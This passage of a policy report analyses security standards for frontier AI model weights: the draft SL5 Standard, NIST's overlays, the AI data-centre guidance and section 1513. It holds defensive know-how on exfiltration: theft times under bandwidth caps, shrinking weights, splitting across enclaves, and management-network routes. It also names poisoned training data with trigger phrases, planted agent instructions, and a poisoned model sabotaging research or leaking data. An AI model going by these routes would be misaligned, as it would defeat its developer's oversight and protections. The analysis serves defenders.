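Version 0.1 of the standard contains only measures that a company has to plan years ahead, such as those for buildings, chips and staff programmes. A company will need many other controls to reach SL5, and Thiergart and colleagues plan to map IL6 and its sources, including FedRAMP High, to SL5 in later versions. Until then, a company that has implemented FedRAMP High can't look up which of its controls it should keep, strengthen or drop.

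The mapping must resolve at least one conflict. IL6 admits only US citizens, but Thiergart argued in her talk that the AI industry has no time to switch to an all-citizen workforce. If the full standard builds on IL6, its writers will have to replace the citizenship rule with some other check or accept that many researchers can't work on the network. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, the web tool that starts from IL6, is also unfinished. It includes optional additions for companies that treat AI as an insider threat or distrust their construction firms, along with two empty placeholders.

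The draft also has no version for SL4, the next goal for many companies. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps doing some of SL4. That estimate is more than a year old, but if it was roughly right, most companies were then two or three levels below SL5. They can borrow individual measures from the draft, such as hardware limits on output, which RAND's SL4 benchmark also includes, but they would have to decide for themselves which to adopt first.

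### Where the 43 controls come from

The web edition gives a total of 43 controls across 10 families. The table sorts them by their place in NIST's publications, using a count made for this comparison.

| Place in NIST's publications | Number | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| In the NIST High baseline | 21 | AC-4, CM-7(5), IA-3, PS-2, PS-3, PS-6, SA-4, SA-11, SA-17, SA-21, SC-7, SC-7(21), SC-8(1), SC-13, SI-3, SI-7(15), SR-6, SR-9, SR-9(1), SR-10, SR-11 |
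| In the catalogue but in no baseline | 20 | AC-3(2), AC-4(9), AC-4(15), PE-2(3), PE-3(8), PE-19(1), SA-20, SC-7(10), SC-8(5), SC-15(3), SC-28(3), SC-29, SC-32, SC-49, SI-3(10), SI-7(9), SI-7(10), SR-3(1), SR-3(3), SR-5(2) |
| In the catalogue, for the whole organization | 1 | PM-12 |
| Outside the catalogue | 1 | SR-13 |

For FedRAMP High, the first group rises to 22 and the second falls to 19. The only difference is SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, which FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection (SC)* includes in Class D.

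PM-12 has its own row because NIST deliberately leaves programme management controls out of the impact baselines. Counting it as unselected would make the High baseline look weaker than it is. SR-13, the supplier inventory, comes from SP 800-161.

The draft mostly adds detail to the 21 controls it shares with the High baseline. For instance, SC-8(1) requires encryption during transmission. FedRAMP's rules call for FIPS-validated cryptography, and Thiergart and colleagues deliberately go further by requiring at least Level 3 validation for devices that encrypt traffic between sites.

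The draft is less thorough about parameters. It supplies values for nine of the 21 controls and leaves them at least partly to the company for another nine. The remaining three have no parameters. For example, each company decides how often to reassess its suppliers under SR-6. Two companies could therefore both follow the SL5 Standard and still differ on important points, as two FedRAMP providers can.

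SP 800-53 covers less of what a company needs for SL5 than the table suggests. Only SR-13 lies outside the catalogue, but the catalogue's wording is often so general that the real requirement is in the guidance that Thiergart and colleagues add. For example, AC-4(15) requires a check for "unsanctioned information", which NIST's notes illustrate with malicious code. The draft applies it to poisoned training data, which requires quite different tools. For several of the 20 unselected controls, the catalogue has a suitable control but leaves out part of what SL5 requires.

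The draft also has facility requirements, adapted from ICD 705, that match no control. For example, the rooms cannot have windows unless safety codes require them. When a room is empty, guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the material is locked in approved containers, or within five if it is left out.

FedRAMP High includes 22 of the draft SL5 Standard's 43 controls. The draft covers only part of what SL5 requires, and the controls differ greatly in importance, so this does not put FedRAMP High halfway to SL5.

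### An isolated network with stricter enclaves inside

The company develops, trains and uses its most sensitive models on the SL5 Network, which is air-gapped. It can include several data centres and offices, joined by encrypted links, but every device on it must be in a Red Zone, one of the hardened rooms described above.

That network contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected weights and every system that reads them directly. Training, fine-tuning, running the models, and studying their inner workings all happen there. Each enclave must fit in one physical facility. A company may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network.

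In a typical experiment, a researcher might write code in the wider SL5 Network and try it on a less sensitive model. The company tests and signs the code before it enters an enclave, where only programs on an approved list can run. The code then works with the protected model, and the results return to the wider network through a boundary that limits how fast data can leave. If a protected model proposes an experiment and writes the code for it, that code runs in a confined environment in the wider network.

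The division is sensible, because a company could hardly do research if it had to review every line of code in advance, but it also means that untested code runs close to the enclaves. Attackers who get into the wider network still have to cross an enclave's boundary to reach the weights. Weights smuggled out of an enclave are still inside an isolated network, so the thief would need a second way out, such as an insider with a storage device.

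Using two encryptors in a row to protect traffic between sites also makes the link less reliable. If each device works 99.9 percent of the time and fails safely by stopping all traffic, a link with one encryptor is down for about nine hours a year and a link with two for about 18. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for such encryptors as an open question.

All traffic from a Weight Enclave that leaves a Red Zone must also travel through a protected distribution system, which guards the cable with hardened conduit and alarms. The ordinary rules for secure rooms require this only for unencrypted traffic. Such a system is practical between neighbouring buildings, but building one from a remote data centre to an office in San Francisco would be a huge project. The draft's overview mentions protected cables only for "nearby connections", while the detailed requirement covers all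 enclave traffic, so a later version should specify which rule applies to long distances.

Because of the air gap, a company can't serve outside customers from the SL5 Network. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart asked whether a company could keep running models for users at SL5, and under the draft it can do so only for its own staff and research. A model in that network therefore can't be offered to federal agencies through an ordinary FedRAMP cloud service. Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard mainly for a company close to fully automated AI research, which they expect to earn more from its models' internal work than from selling access to them. Before a company reaches that point, giving up its customers would be very expensive.

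### Screening the data that comes in

An isolated network still needs new data, and an attacker can hide an attack in it. Someone might plant documents on the web that teach a model to behave normally until it sees a certain phrase, or place instructions in a file that an AI agent will later read. The draft applies the same checks to training data, test questions, prompts, code, images, audio and video:

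1. The company receives all outside data in a staging area that is physically separate from its internal systems (AC-4).
2. Automated detectors look for poisoned data, attempts to bypass a model's restrictions, and inputs crafted to mislead it (AC-4(15)).
3. Data that passes can enter. Data that a detector flags or can't process goes into quarantine.
4. People review the quarantined data, either all of it or a sample (AC-4(9)).
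5. The company keeps examples of the attacks it finds and records which version of the detector checked each set of data, so it can scan the data again when the detectors improve (SI-3(10)).

The second step is the weak point. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Under AC-4(9), human reviewers see only what a detector has flagged, so a poisoned document that the detectors miss can enter without anyone reading it.

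More sensitive detectors would catch more attacks, but they could also create far more work for reviewers. If a company imported a billion documents and its detectors wrongly flagged one in a thousand, reviewers would have a million harmless documents to check. At five minutes each, this would take one person about 42 years of full-time work. The draft understandably allows sampling, but a sample of the flagged data shows little about the attacks that the detectors missed.

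Rescanning old data also has limits. If a better detector finds poisoned data in a file already used to train a model, the company still has to find out what the model learned from it and perhaps retrain the model.

Thiergart and colleagues require companies to isolate incoming data now and fund research into better detectors, but acknowledge that the threat will remain until there are breakthroughs. This seems a fair position for a first draft, and the gap matters less for theft than for sabotage. A poisoned model might write weak security code or try to leak information, but it would still have to get the weights past the enclave's boundary. No similar barrier limits the harm if the model quietly makes the company's research worse.

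### SC-7(10): one control with two meanings

SC-7(10) requires an organization to prevent the exfiltration of information and to test its defences at a frequency it chooses. In notes that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST suggests methods such as watching for unusual traffic volumes, looking for hidden messages, and using software that recognizes sensitive data. FedRAMP adds no guidance and sets no frequency, so a cloud provider could plausibly meet the control with monitoring software and a yearly test.

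All of these methods rely on recognizing a theft, and a capable attacker will try to disguise it as normal traffic. Storm-0558 did this well enough to keep access to State Department email for a month. An attacker who goes undetected for an afternoon may be able to copy an entire model over an ordinary connection.

The draft uses the same control to require a physical limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. The limit is in hardware, so an attacker who takes over every computer in the enclave still can't send data any faster. Monitoring continues, but the limit works even if nobody notices the theft.

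The table shows how long a thief would need to steal one terabyte of weights at different limits on outbound data. The third column assumes the thief first shrinks the file to a quarter of its size. The last column assumes the thief also takes a different part of the smaller file from each of ten enclaves that hold the same model.

| Outbound limit | Whole file | Shrunk to a quarter | Shrunk, through ten enclaves |
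|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years | 7.6 months | 23 days |

At 100 kilobits a second, a thief who went unnoticed for a month could take about 32 gigabytes, or 3 percent of the original file. Few other measures give a defender so much time. The thief would also have to share the connection with legitimate traffic, and would need ten times as long if they used only a tenth of the capacity to avoid attention.

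### When the limit protects less than it seems to

Thiergart and colleagues state the main assumption, which is that the weights are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. If they are not, the company needs a different control.

The assumption holds easily for a few hundred researchers reading text, but it is less certain for automated research, which is the draft's main use case. If 10,000 copies of a model each write 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, they produce 16 megabits a second in total. A limit high enough for that output would let a terabyte out in less than six days.

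The draft suggests several ways to reduce the traffic. The company can remove a model's intermediate reasoning and send only the answer, combine many results into one summary, or have the protected model write a general plan for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out. If nine-tenths of the text in the example were reasoning that could stay inside, the necessary limit would fall to 1.6 megabits a second, and the theft would take 58 days. Compressing the remaining text would lower the limit further. However, researchers may want to read the removed reasoning, especially if they suspect that a model is misbehaving.

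The draft does not discuss the possibility that a thief also compresses the weights. Developers often store each weight with fewer bits so that a model costs less to run, usually with some loss of quality. A thief could compress the weights this way inside the enclave and, as the table shows, cut the transfer time from 93 days to 23. A company should therefore calculate its limit from the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing, which may be much smaller than the file on its disks.

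Partial theft weakens the limit in a similar way. A thief who already has an earlier version of the model may be able to reconstruct the new one from the changes alone, which may take up far less space. Part of a model can also help someone build a replacement, as Qaiss and colleagues found with the early layers of small image networks.

The draft describes a limit on outbound flows from enclaves but does not set a total for the company, so ten enclaves with the same model could together leak it ten times as fast as one. The company could avoid this by dividing one overall allowance among the enclaves, though this would slow research in each.

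The cap can still help, since even in the table's last column, a limit of 100 kilobits a second gives the defenders more than three weeks, compared with minutes on a fast connection. The draft adds the substance that SC-7(10) lacks in SP 800-53, but it doesn't set the most important value, the bandwidth limit itself. Without that number, an outsider can learn little from the phrase "a hardware bandwidth limit." Thiergart and colleagues list the right thresholds as an open question and also let the company decide how often to run exfiltration tests.

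### The cost to training and research

Developers sometimes spread one training run over several sites, and the machines must repeatedly exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself. Under the draft, any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the bandwidth limit must go on encrypted storage devices that someone carries between buildings.

The main difficulty is delay rather than the amount of data. One terabyte carried by courier once a day is equal to a steady connection of about 93 megabits a second, but sites that used to exchange updates throughout the day would do so only once, so each would spend hours working from an outdated version of the model. Thiergart and colleagues offer a daily exchange as a speculative way to do one form of training, and concede that training across distant sites may prove infeasible. A company that can build one large enough data centre avoids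 the problem but then depends on a single site.

The courier also creates a new target. An interceptor who copied an encrypted device in transit would need only the key, which is small enough to pass through even a tight bandwidth cap almost immediately. Protection then depends on the hardware that holds the keys. The draft requires "appropriate physical safeguards" for this hardware but doesn't specify them.

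A later version of the standard might allow faster connections between sites if encryptors in series proved strong enough to protect a long-distance link from a state attacker. In the June web edition of *Open Questions*, the SL5 Task Force still asks for evidence on this point and for new ways to train models across sites that exchange data by courier.

Daily research would also slow down. The draft prohibits interactive coding inside an enclave, so a researcher couldn't write a line, look at the result and decide what to try next. Each new version of the code must first pass testing and be signed. If that took an hour, a researcher who normally makes 30 small changes a day would probably make no more than eight. Trying the code on a weaker model first would help with ordinary mistakes, but it would help less with studying behaviour that appears only in the strongest model, the behaviour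 safety researchers most need to understand.

The rules for entering Red Zones could take up even more time. Every place with access to the SL5 Network, including offices, must be in a Red Zone, and only custodians of the weights may enter without an escort. Taken literally, these rules would require a custodian to stay with an ordinary researcher at their desk all day. If one custodian could watch five people, 400 researchers would need 80 escorts. Making the researchers custodians would solve the staffing problem but greatly enlarge the group that the company trusts most. A separate, less strict zone for offices that can't reach the weights directly would be better, but the draft does not provide one.

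In 2025, before the draft existed, Thiergart warned that the extreme separation of information usual in government programmes would reduce the AI industry's productivity too much, and that few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. Allowing remote offices on the network is one response to the relocation problem. On productivity, Thiergart and colleagues say that they want both strong security and effective operations, and that they may change the requirements in response to new evidence. No one has published measurements of how much the proposed rules would slow a real research team, so the size of the slowdown is still largely a guess.

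### Who checks the company

Under the draft, the company's own security chief or site security manager accredits its secure rooms, in place of a government official. A private developer may have no alternative, because the government has no general duty to accredit rooms for companies that don't do classified work.

The SL5 Standard is weaker than FedRAMP on this point. A cloud provider hires its FedRAMP assessor, but the assessor belongs to another organization, and FedRAMP and the agencies can review the results. An SL5 facility could open without any outsider having inspected it. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

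The company also makes many of the decisions that determine how hard the test is. It sets the bandwidth limit and the capability threshold above which a model needs SL5 protection. It also selects which of the government's rules for secure rooms apply, depending on whether it is worried only about theft or also about sabotage. A company under commercial pressure could set the threshold just above its best-selling model and keep serving that model to the public without breaking any rule in the draft.

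Independent accreditation would be the obvious improvement. It could come from the government, where a company has classified contracts, or from an assessor that the company doesn't choose. Some requirements would still be hard for any inspector to judge, such as whether private vetting has found a planted employee. The bandwidth limit is much easier to check, because an inspector can send data out of the enclave as fast as the equipment allows, measure the rate, and calculate how long the smallest useful copy of the model would take to leave.

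## Government efforts to write AI security requirements

The SL5 Standard is a private project, and no law requires a company to follow it. The federal government has started its own work. NIST is adapting SP 800-53 to AI systems and studying the security of AI data centres, and Congress has told the Defense Department to set security rules for the AI it acquires. As of October 2026, none of this work is publicly known to have produced a binding requirement to protect model weights.

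### NIST's overlays for AI

In August 2025, NIST proposed a series of overlays called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). It renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026 because an executive order had told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The scope did not change. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still lists five use cases, one of which covers software as simple as a program that screens job applications.

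NIST plans to publish an overview and four volumes of overlays, with both kinds of agent system in one volume.

| Planned volume | Subject | Fullest public text |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and methodology | Annotated outline, January 2026 |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Annotated outline, January 2026 |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Short description |
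| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers | Short description |
| IR 8605D | Using AI agents, singly or in groups | Short description |

The project is behind schedule. NIST first hoped to issue a public draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January it set a new target of June 2026 for the first two volumes. The project page, updated in October, lists nothing later than the January outline. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The overlays will be voluntary.

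The volume on AI developers matters most for model weights, which the project page names among the components that the overlays will address. For that volume, NIST plans to match SP 800-53 controls to the parts of a model that are critical for security, according to its *COSAiS Use Cases*. SP 800-218A, an AI supplement to the secure software framework that RAND includes at SL2, would supply the list of those parts. NIST describes this work as "resources pending".

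### Starting from the Moderate baseline

NIST's January outline (2026) assumes that an AI system has a moderate impact level and that its owner has already implemented the Moderate baseline. The overlay then adds or adapts controls for risks specific to AI. It therefore starts well below FedRAMP High, without controls such as SC-7(21), on isolating parts of a system, and SR-9, on tamper protection.

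Moderate is a reasonable choice for the outline's two examples, a company that predicts when its equipment will fail and another that screens job applicants. A foreign intelligence service would hardly spend $1 billion to steal either model. Moderate would be a poor starting point for the volume on developers, whose models might be worth that much.

NIST has said it intends to revisit the assumption and has asked for alternatives. Until NIST publishes a later draft, nobody outside the project can tell whether it has changed its mind. A company that has implemented FedRAMP High could still apply the overlay, but a company that has implemented only Moderate could also correctly claim to have followed the overlay.

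The overlay would add some strong controls that NIST High lacks, such as SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, and SA-17(3), on formal verification. But of the 59 controls and enhancements the outline proposes, only four also appear among the SL5 Standard's 43 controls: SC-7(10), SC-32, SI-3 and SR-11. The outline proposes nothing from the personnel security family. NIST warns that the list is incomplete, so later drafts may fill some of these gaps.

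The 11 sample controls that NIST worked out in more detail give a better idea of how demanding the overlay might be. NIST added explanatory notes to all 11 but did not change the requirement itself in any of them. It proposed a parameter value for only one, RA-5, which covers vulnerability scanning. The organization would scan when it deploys a system, after significant changes, and at "organization-defined intervals", so it would still decide how often to do routine scans.

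The notes on AC-6, the least privilege control, would be useful to an AI developer. They extend the control to AI agents and training pipelines, and suggest giving each its own identity with access only to particular datasets, model artifacts and computers. An agent that tests code would then have no permission to open the weights.

The notes on SC-7(10) are poorly suited to protecting model weights. They mainly address attackers who learn about a model or its training data by using the deployed application. NIST applies the control to deployment and maintenance but not to training, reasoning that exfiltration may do less harm during training and that ordinary IT methods may prevent it. At a frontier developer, the danger may well be greatest during training and research, when many people and programs work with the weights and the company repeatedly saves copies of them. The outline refers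 to "model artifacts" but never specifically to weights.

### The Action Plan and AI data centres

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST's first response, a year later, was *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft of SP 800-239. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a security overlay. Guo and Tomlinson plan to use that overlay as a basis for later guidelines.

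Guo and Tomlinson describe much the same threats as RAND does. They warn of insiders who steal models, and they count autonomous AI agents as insiders. They also warn of states that put backdoors in servers and accelerators, and of side channels between customers who share machines. The defences they suggest include confidential computing, human approval for critical actions, and limits on how fast data enters and leaves some high-security sites.

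Such a limit works only if it covers every way out. Each server has a small management computer that lets administrators restart the server or change its firmware remotely. Guo and Tomlinson explain that these computers use a separate management network and run independently of the server's operating system. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report based partly on input from 21 experts, lists management networks among the routes a thief could use to steal weights. A company that limits only its main gateway could leave the management network open.

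The draft contains no list of controls and no security levels. Guo and Tomlinson say it is important to categorize the security requirements for weights and other data, but they have not yet done so. They also leave the security of staff, buildings and supply chains to a related initiative, which would therefore have to supply most of the defences against a bribed technician or an altered accelerator.

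The public comment period ended on 25 September 2026, and there is no known final version. The guidance will be voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley expects that agencies may write it into contracts, as they have done with SP 800-53 (*A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, Mondaq, 2026).

The Action Plan's provision has therefore led to a useful study but not yet to a standard. The next draft should state how capable an attacker the data centre must be able to stop. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), another think-tank report, includes "highly motivated and capable nation-state actors" in its threat model for frontier training sites. A standard designed to stop those attackers would differ greatly from one for ordinary commercial data centres.

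### What section 1513 requires

Congress went further in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs the defence secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI. The secretary must then amend the department's procurement rules, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow the framework. The lawyer Ferraro, in *CMMC for AI*, calls the provision an important first.

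Section 1513 applies to AI systems that the department acquires and to the components used in developing and running them. The definition expressly includes model weights, source code, training data and details of algorithms. The rules cover any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under an agreement with the department.

| Threat | Does section 1513 name it? | What remains unclear |
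|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Yes, through the definition and a clause on theft of AI systems | How much protection is enough |
| Insiders | Yes, as a risk to and from the department's workforce | Whether this includes a developer's staff |
| Supply chain | Yes, including counterfeit parts and poisoned data | How to deal with genuine parts altered at the factory |
| Highly capable attackers | Yes, as "highly capable cyber threat actors" | Which attackers qualify; the text does not mention states |
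| Side channels | No | Whether the department will treat them as a "relevant aspect" of security |

On a plain reading, the rules could apply to systems that a FedRAMP authorization does not cover, such as the cluster where the developer trained the model. But they would not apply to a model that the department has not acquired. A developer may use its newest model internally for months before selling it, and during that time the law might not cover its most valuable weights.

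Section 1513 also bases security on the right kind of harm, requiring protection proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk of the technology "being stolen or tampered with". A frontier model that writes an agency's routine letters could therefore need strong protection, even if its FIPS 199 rating was low.

The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems. For these, the strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". National security systems include those used for intelligence, military command and classified information, and their safeguards vary widely. If the department modeled these requirements on IL6, a contractor would probably fall somewhat below SL3, based on the earlier estimate for IL6.

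The department will probably produce another list of controls, because Congress told it to draw on NIST's SP 800 series as far as feasible and to extend existing schemes such as CMMC. The department must also weigh the security benefits of its requirements against how much they would slow AI development. This gives contractors a statutory argument against the most disruptive measures, such as isolated networks.

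### What the department has produced

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the procurement rule. It required only a progress report to the congressional defence committees within 180 days (by 16 June 2026). No framework, proposed rule or progress report is publicly known, though the department may have sent Congress a report without publishing it.

The department has issued other instructions for buying AI. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes contract language on truthfulness and political neutrality. A contractor has 15 business days to respond after the department notifies it of a suspect answer. These rules concern a model's output and don't protect the model from theft.

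The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP and buys technology for many agencies, has a security clause for language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause covers the data that agencies put into a model and the answers they get, but not the developer's weights. It applies only when the language model is a material feature of what the government buys. GSA's first draft would have banned AI components that non-US entities made, developed or controlled, but the agency dropped the ban after industry criticism.

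### RAND's comparison of governance models

A standard has little effect if the companies that most need it can ignore it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a later RAND report, compares four ways of getting developers to improve their security. It draws on a study of seven American compliance regimes, including some for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, and on interviews with experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity.

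| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

Mandatory standards would require Congress to pass a new law and create an institute in the Commerce Department. All developers of high-risk general-purpose models would have to comply. The institute could inspect sites, require quarterly risk reports, arrange independent government penetration tests, and suspend a company's operations. One goal of its requirements would be protection against nation-states, and Mitch and colleagues rate this approach the most likely to achieve it.

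Authorization for federal use would work through an AI extension of FedRAMP. A developer would submit a security plan, pass an outside assessment and undergo regular scans, and it could lose its authorization if it broke the rules. Mitch and colleagues rate the security "Medium" mainly because participation is voluntary. A developer that earns most of its money elsewhere could give up federal sales, so requirements that were too strict would drive companies away.

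The federal-use model is also weak at protecting weights because it assigns its High, Medium and Low tiers by the sensitivity of the data and the impact of a loss. Unless the government changed that method, the letter-writing model could again end up in the lowest tier.

An industry consortium would probably understand the technical problems better, and companies might take rules they had helped to write more seriously. But they could keep the rules weak enough for everyone to join. Self-regulation with government help could still improve some areas, such as staff vetting. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to the government's vetting programmes, which a company would need for SL5.

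These ratings are informed judgements about regimes that don't exist yet, and the "High" rating depends on several things going right. Mitch and colleagues expect the mandatory requirements to draw on NIST standards "if developed", which NIST is still working on. They also found that compliance regimes work less well when the responsible body lacks resources or expertise, a risk that FedRAMP's long review of GCC High illustrates. An institute that had to test every frontier developer against state-level attacks would need far more people, many of whom AI companies would also want to hire.

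A mandatory regime also looks unlikely in the near term. An executive order of June 2026 created a process for developers to work with the government before they release frontier models. The process is expressly voluntary and involves no licence, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The order deals with models' cyber capabilities rather than the theft of weights, but it suggests that the administration has little interest in the powers that Mitch and colleagues describe.

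### Controls, attackers or levels

The government could write AI security requirements in at least three ways. It could add AI controls to a baseline, specify in law the attacker that developers must defend against, or require a security level and let developers choose the measures.

Adding controls is the easiest option to put into practice. Many companies already implement SP 800-53, assessors know how to check it, and an agency can write a control into a contract. If a company falls short, the assessor can point to the control it failed. This helps in a dispute, because it is much easier to establish whether a company requires two people to approve an export of weights than whether it is "secure enough."

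NIST's overlays are most likely to fail by listing many controls but requiring too little. NIST writes for thousands of organizations, most of which have nothing a foreign state would spend years trying to steal, so it has good reason to let each one decide how strict its controls should be. A frontier developer could then implement every control in its weakest permitted form. The process is also slow. Under NIST's current plan, at least 16 months will pass between the first proposal and the final overlays, and AI systems may change considerably in that time.

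Specifying which attackers security must stop would settle the purpose of the requirements before anyone argues about the measures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does this for nuclear plants. It defines the kind of attack a plant must withstand, keeps the details secret, and stages mock assaults to test the guards. An operator can't pass by having a fence of the right height if the mock attackers get over it.

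Defining the attacker in contract terms is difficult. Section 1513 refers to highly capable attackers without defining them, then directs the department to existing lists of controls. The final rule could easily omit the attacker altogether. The comparison with nuclear plants also has limits, because a mock assault can come fairly close to a real attack by a small armed group, but no exercise can reproduce a top-priority state operation.

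Requiring a security level, such as SL4, would let developers look for better or cheaper methods. Suppose a company can't buy accelerators that block the host from their memory without relying on the CPU. It would fail a rule that listed this feature, but if the rule required SL4 instead, it could try to get equivalent protection from stricter physical access controls and an isolated network. The government could also raise the required level as models became more capable, without rewriting hundreds of controls.

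This freedom would make the rule hard to enforce. Even RAND's experts disagreed about the upper levels, and a developer would look for a lenient assessor. Two companies could both claim SL4 even if one limited its outbound data in hardware and the other only bought better monitoring software. Outsiders might not learn which claim was wrong until someone had stolen the weights.

A combination of specific requirements and required outcomes would probably work best. Mitch and colleagues describe a mandatory model close to this, which also includes government penetration tests. For outbound data, the required outcome might be that a foreign intelligence service should not be able to copy a model within a month of breaking into the network. A control would require a hardware limit strict enough to meet that goal, and an inspector would test it.

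The government could test this approach without a new law. Section 1513 already directs the Defense Department to put security requirements into its AI contracts, so the department could start with the few most capable models it acquires. Developers could still refuse the contracts, and the requirements would not cover models the department had not acquired. But the department would find out what nobody yet knows, which is how much such a requirement costs and whether inspectors can enforce it.
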